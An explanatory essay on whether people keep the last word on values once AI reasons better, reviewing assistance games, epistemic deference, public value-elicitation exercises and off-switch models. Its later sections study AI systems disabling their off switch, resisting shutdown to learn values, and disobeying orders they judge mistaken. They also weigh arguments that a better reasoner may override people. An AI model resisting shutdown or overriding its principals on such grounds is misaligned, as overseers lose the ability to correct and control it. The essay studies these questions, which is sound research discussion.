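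## Do people keep the last word on values when a system reasons better than they do?

People who can't understand a piece of AI research can still say whether they want what it would make possible. Their guidance about values might therefore stay useful after their guidance about facts stops helping. But most decisions involve both values and facts, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a better reasoner could correct people's values as well as their factual beliefs.

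### Do values go out of date?

Suppose a town is considering a lower speed limit that would save two lives a year and add five minutes a day to the journeys of 10,000 drivers. The drivers would lose about 300,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 17 years for each life saved. If an AI system predicts accidents and traffic better than the town's engineers, the town should use its figures instead of theirs. But however good the figures are, they don't settle whether saving a life justifies taking 17 years from drivers, five minutes at a time.

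New facts can still make a resident's vote outdated. If she opposed the lower limit only because she thought it would save nobody, better predictions should change her mind without changing her values.

Better information alone doesn't explain why later generations rejected slavery, because many people who once defended it knew what it involved. If people's values have improved since then, today's values probably contain mistakes too, and a better reasoner might notice them before people do.

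Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of school meals. Most parents want meat on the menu. The system agrees with them about nutrition and farming, but after considering every moral argument it can find, it concludes that raising animals for meat is seriously wrong. Should it still serve meat?

### Four answers to a moral disagreement

If people's preferences settle the matter, the system should serve meat. Much of the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rests on the view that they do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the principles behind that work. A machine should try to satisfy people's preferences instead of pursuing its own goals, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about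 them. Under these principles, a better reasoner could tell the parents things they didn't know, but it couldn't discover that they want the wrong thing.

Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes its author rewriting an article several times while frowning and cursing the keyboard. A system that took this at face value might conclude that he likes writing and deleting articles. It also matters whose preferences count. With school meals, the children who eat them have preferences, and the animals presumably do too.

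The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference counts against people keeping the last word. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that a superintelligence's beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to them whenever we can. If moral questions have correct answers, human moral guidance becomes less useful as systems improve, just as factual guidance does, and the system's conclusion about meat is better evidence than the parents' opinion.

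Evolutionary debunking arguments give people a further reason to doubt their moral judgement. On this view, evolution favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine how such arguments affect the main technical approaches to alignment. If the arguments are right, asking more people wouldn't help much, because everyone would share evolved biases. A system that learned morality from human writing might share them too.

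Deference also requires some way to tell that a system is better at moral reasoning. People can check a forecaster's predictions against events, but they can't check moral judgements that way, and superhuman ability in mathematics is not evidence of superhuman ability in ethics. Bostrom discusses a compromise in which the system does what people would want on reflection, as long as that is morally permissible. Dale and Saad argue for a parliamentary approach, which usually gives competing moral theories votes in proportion to how plausible they seem.

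Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is also based on what people would want on reflection. The system would work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. If nearly all the parents would give up meat after years of careful thought, the system can stop serving it now, but if they would split evenly, there is no common wish to act on.

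Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that it is unclear how a system should work this out, and that people couldn't inspect the result. People might also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, so whoever designed the reflection would have a lot of influence. And a system that predicts its critics will eventually agree could dismiss any objection they make today.

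The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory. On this view, consulting people matters for legitimacy even if the system reasons better than they do. The system could tell the parents why it objects to meat, but it should abide by a fair decision, as a civil servant does after losing an argument with a minister. This gives people the most durable role, since nobody loses their vote for being a worse reasoner. But a fair procedure can still produce cruel results, including for animals, which have no vote.

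### Asking the public

Developers have begun to consult the public about how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. This project, Collective Constitutional AI, used the online platform Polis to find rules supported across groups that often disagree. Anthropic then trained a model on those rules.

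Suppose 60% of participants belong to one group and 40% to another. If 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one support a rule, it has 61% support overall. A rule that 60% of each group supports has 60% support overall, but a method designed to find common ground would rank it higher.

A vague statement can easily appeal to everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues, who propose a rival method, point out that the exercise produced statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". The parents could all agree that the system should do the right thing about school meals and still disagree about what it should serve.

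In August 2025, OpenAI published a comparable exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the Spec. It then changed some passages but not others. Ranking actual responses avoids some of the vagueness of general rules. In both exercises, though, the company chose the questions and made the final decisions about how to use the answers, so the public's role was advisory.

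### Interviews, values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues' method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts from the idea that people who disagree about rules may agree more about what the rules are meant to protect. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend, wanting a place where they can talk intimately expresses a value, but needing the restaurant to be open is only practical.

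The researchers tried the method on 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how to deal with a boy who refuses to do his homework, or what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The process then worked like this:

1. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If she offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it might ask what good thing the rule protects, or what she paid attention to when she faced a similar choice.
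2. The model turns her answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. She can edit the card until she is satisfied. For the abortion question, one participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl find people with more life experience.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, using the cards that participants have produced. Each participant reads three of these and says whether the person in the story became wiser.

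Here, a value is wiser than another if it clarifies what was important about the other value or balances it with other concerns. If most participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a particular situation, such as advising someone in distress, the researchers add a link between the two. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints. The values and links together form the moral graph, which had 85 values and 100 links in the trial.

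The researchers picked the winning values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value scores higher when people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. Suppose 40 people judge value A wiser than value B, and 10 people judge value D wiser than A. A has the most votes, but its score adds to D's. With PageRank's usual settings, the scores of B, A and D are in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57, so D wins even though nobody compared it with B.

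This lets an insight rank highest even if few people have had it. It also assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. The researchers found some support for this assumption but say it needs more testing.

About 97% of participants got a values card, and the median participant took 15 minutes to finish. Some 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises for comparison, and participants rated the moral graph process higher on every question about legitimacy. But they were rating the process, and hadn't seen how a model trained on the graph would behave.

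The researchers also looked for signs that the method could find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 conversations, participants said they had considered or had an abortion. The most common value in those conversations was "informed autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and only 22% of the 60 conversations expressed that value.

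### Could a wiser system extend the graph?

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that their method will still work with a superintelligent system. Such a system could propose new values and links, and people, along with weaker AI systems they oversee, could check them. The school system would have to offer the parents a value they recognised as wiser than their own, rather than simply take meat off the menu. The proposal extends a more general hope, that people can check what they couldn't have produced, to values. The trial gives this hope some support, since participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser than theirs.

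Its weak point is the stories, which the researchers designed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. AI systems can already out-argue champion debaters, so a more capable one could probably make a bad change of values sound wise. Researchers could test for this by writing equally persuasive stories for changes in both directions and checking whether people still judge the same value wiser.

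The method may also work less well where people's interests conflict. If people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A, the graph has no winner. The researchers expect such cycles on questions where one side gains only if another loses, and suggest settling them by voting or by giving people separate models. The American trial produced only one small cycle, but it is unclear whether people from very different cultures would agree as much.

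The researchers also didn't train a model on the graph. They suggest finding the winning value for each point in a conversation, then having people or an AI model rate how well possible responses follow that value's card, which could provide training data. Detailed cards should make the responses easier to rate than vague principles would, but a system could still learn to exploit the raters' mistakes. Anthropic did train a model with its constitution, though the constitution was vaguer than the cards.

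### Moral judgements without human labels

Developers might not need to ask people for moral judgements if language models have already learned them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* using Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which has a model label examples so that the labels fit together. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had not been trained as chatbots.

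On everyday moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. They were more accurate than the judgements of the models' chatbot versions, and training on them worked about as well as training on human labels. Results were more mixed on a second benchmark, which covered several kinds of moral reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant.

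Accuracy here means agreement with people. The everyday claims come from a collection of crowdsourced judgements that its creators describe as a record of participants' views, not a standard to follow. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain helped create the second benchmark, which excludes ambiguous cases.

The results therefore suggest that models learn widely shared moral opinions from human writing. They can't show whether a system could improve on those opinions, because the scoring penalises a model for correctly disagreeing with the crowd.

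Alizadeh and colleagues also found less social bias with ICM. They asked the models whether people with various identities have, or should have, particular human rights. The models' ordinary answers were wrong about 12% of the time, compared with 4% for ICM. But affirming every right scores well on this test, and ICM favours labels that are easy to predict from one another. A model could meet both criteria by labelling every statement true, so part of the improvement may have little to do with moral reasoning.

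### Does a capable system have a reason to ask?

Collecting people's values is useful only if a system takes them into account. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot designed to benefit a person would let her overrule it. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much it would benefit her. It can act straight away, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

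Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +2 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −1.5. If the robot acts without asking, the action is worth 0.6 on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1.5). If she always knows whether the action is good and allows it only when it is, asking is worth 1.2 on average (0.6 × 2). The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone because it learns from her decision whether the action is good.

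Now suppose she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth:

1.2 × (1 − e) − 0.6 × e = 1.2 − 1.8e

This is more than 0.6 only if e is less than one third. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking pays if the judge errs less than |
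|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.30 | 1.60 | 16% |
| 95% | 1.83 | 1.90 | 4% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.8% |

When the robot is 95% confident, even a perfect judge adds only about 0.08 to the expected payoff, so the harm from a short delay could outweigh the benefit of asking. But that benefit also depends on the stakes. If the loss from the bad outcome were 20 instead of 1.5, a robot that was 95% confident would still do better to ask a judge who was wrong a third of the time.

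Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume more realistically that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution, its incentive to ask is:

σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance around that estimate. The chance that the person allows the action rises with its value at an average rate r, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her decisions don't depend on the action's value, r is zero and asking her has no benefit. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure it should drive there safely, and the toddler wouldn't know what to do if something went wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch.

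*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but an underconfident one achieves little, so designers can't keep a robot deferential simply by making it as uncertain as possible.

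### Learning when to disobey

A system that keeps consulting people also learns from them, which gives it less reason to consult them later. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from someone who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. A robot that always obeys repeats her mistakes, but one that works out her preferences from all her orders so far can overrule the orders that don't fit. The researchers proved that, with an accurate model of her, the best robot of this second kind does better on average than one that always obeys, unless she never makes mistakes.

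As the robot learns from a person, it obeys her less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. When she makes more mistakes, the robot takes longer to learn from her, but the eventual benefit of acting on what it has learned instead of her orders is larger.

All this assumes that the robot's model includes everything its owner cares about. Suppose a coffee robot's model includes strength and price but not sleep. The robot learns that its owner likes strong coffee, so when she orders a decaf late one evening, it treats the order as a mistake and makes her an espresso. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much safer. It made the robots more obedient, and they still did better than if they had always obeyed.

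The researchers suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. It obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any preferences in its model could explain each order on its own. If it often finds none, it goes on obeying. This helped the robots that were missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. But the check wouldn't catch every gap. A single order for decaf would pass, because a taste for weak coffee would explain it. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

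### The problem of fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out the view of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that learning could leave a system with no reason to defer. Suppose people try to switch off a system, and it concludes that its best guess about their values was wrong. Two theories of those values remain, each 50% likely to be right, and anything good under one is worthless under the other.

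If complete success is worth 1, acting on either theory is worth 0.5. Letting people switch the system off might be worth 0.7, because they know what they want but are less capable of achieving it. But if the system avoided being switched off, learned from people which theory is right and then acted on it, the result might be worth nearly 1. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

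This might be harmless if the system ended up with the right values, but it is dangerous if the designers gave the system a faulty rule for working out people's values from their behaviour. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a system that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system has a reason to ask people about the colour, but once it learns that the answer is red, it has no further use for their opinion and disregards their horror at the paperclips.

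Making the system believe it can never find out which theory is right wouldn't solve the problem. The system has a reason to let people take over only if what they do depends on the right values, and in that case it could learn those values by watching them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

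### Russell's reply

In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell objected that the argument assumes a system that has become certain of something badly wrong. A well-designed system would start by treating a wide range of values as plausible and narrow them down gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it was still unsure. Staying switched on to learn is also an action that people might object to, for example if the system were blocking a railway line, so it would have a reason to ask about that too unless it was certain they wouldn't mind.

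Yudkowsky replied that a system could stop consulting people before it was certain, once it estimated that more evidence wouldn't be worth collecting. He also thinks any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write down would lead to values so far from human ones that pursuing them would be disastrous.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that they mainly disagree about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of people's values that nobody can correct. This could happen, for example, if the model is missing features that matter to people, a problem Milli and colleagues describe. If the coffee robot's model leaves out sleep, the robot can't learn that its owner cares about sleep, however many orders it receives.

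Russell also argued that a small error wouldn't matter much. If the system's values differed from people's by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. His argument is reasonable if the system slightly misjudges how good each outcome is. But a system could get 999 of the things people care about exactly right and leave out one. It might then sacrifice that one completely for a tiny gain in the others.

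Developers would also need a way to build this kind of uncertainty into a system. Astral Codex Ten points out that the usual methods of training neural networks have no obvious place for an instruction to pursue a person's unknown preferences. Russell replied that this problem applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

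Even if Russell is right, the system in these models consults people because their decisions give it information, not because they have a right to decide. Someone who cares about legitimacy would want it to ask them even when it could predict their answer, just as a government can't use reliable polls as a reason to cancel an election.

Designers could treat being consulted as something people value in itself. In the earlier example, if acting without permission reduced the payoff by 0.2, a robot that was 95% confident would ask any judge who erred less than 14% of the time, up from 4%. It would still stop asking once it was confident enough. A strict rule to accept being switched off wouldn't depend on the system's confidence, but *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that many researchers have found it hard to design useful agents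 that follow such a rule.
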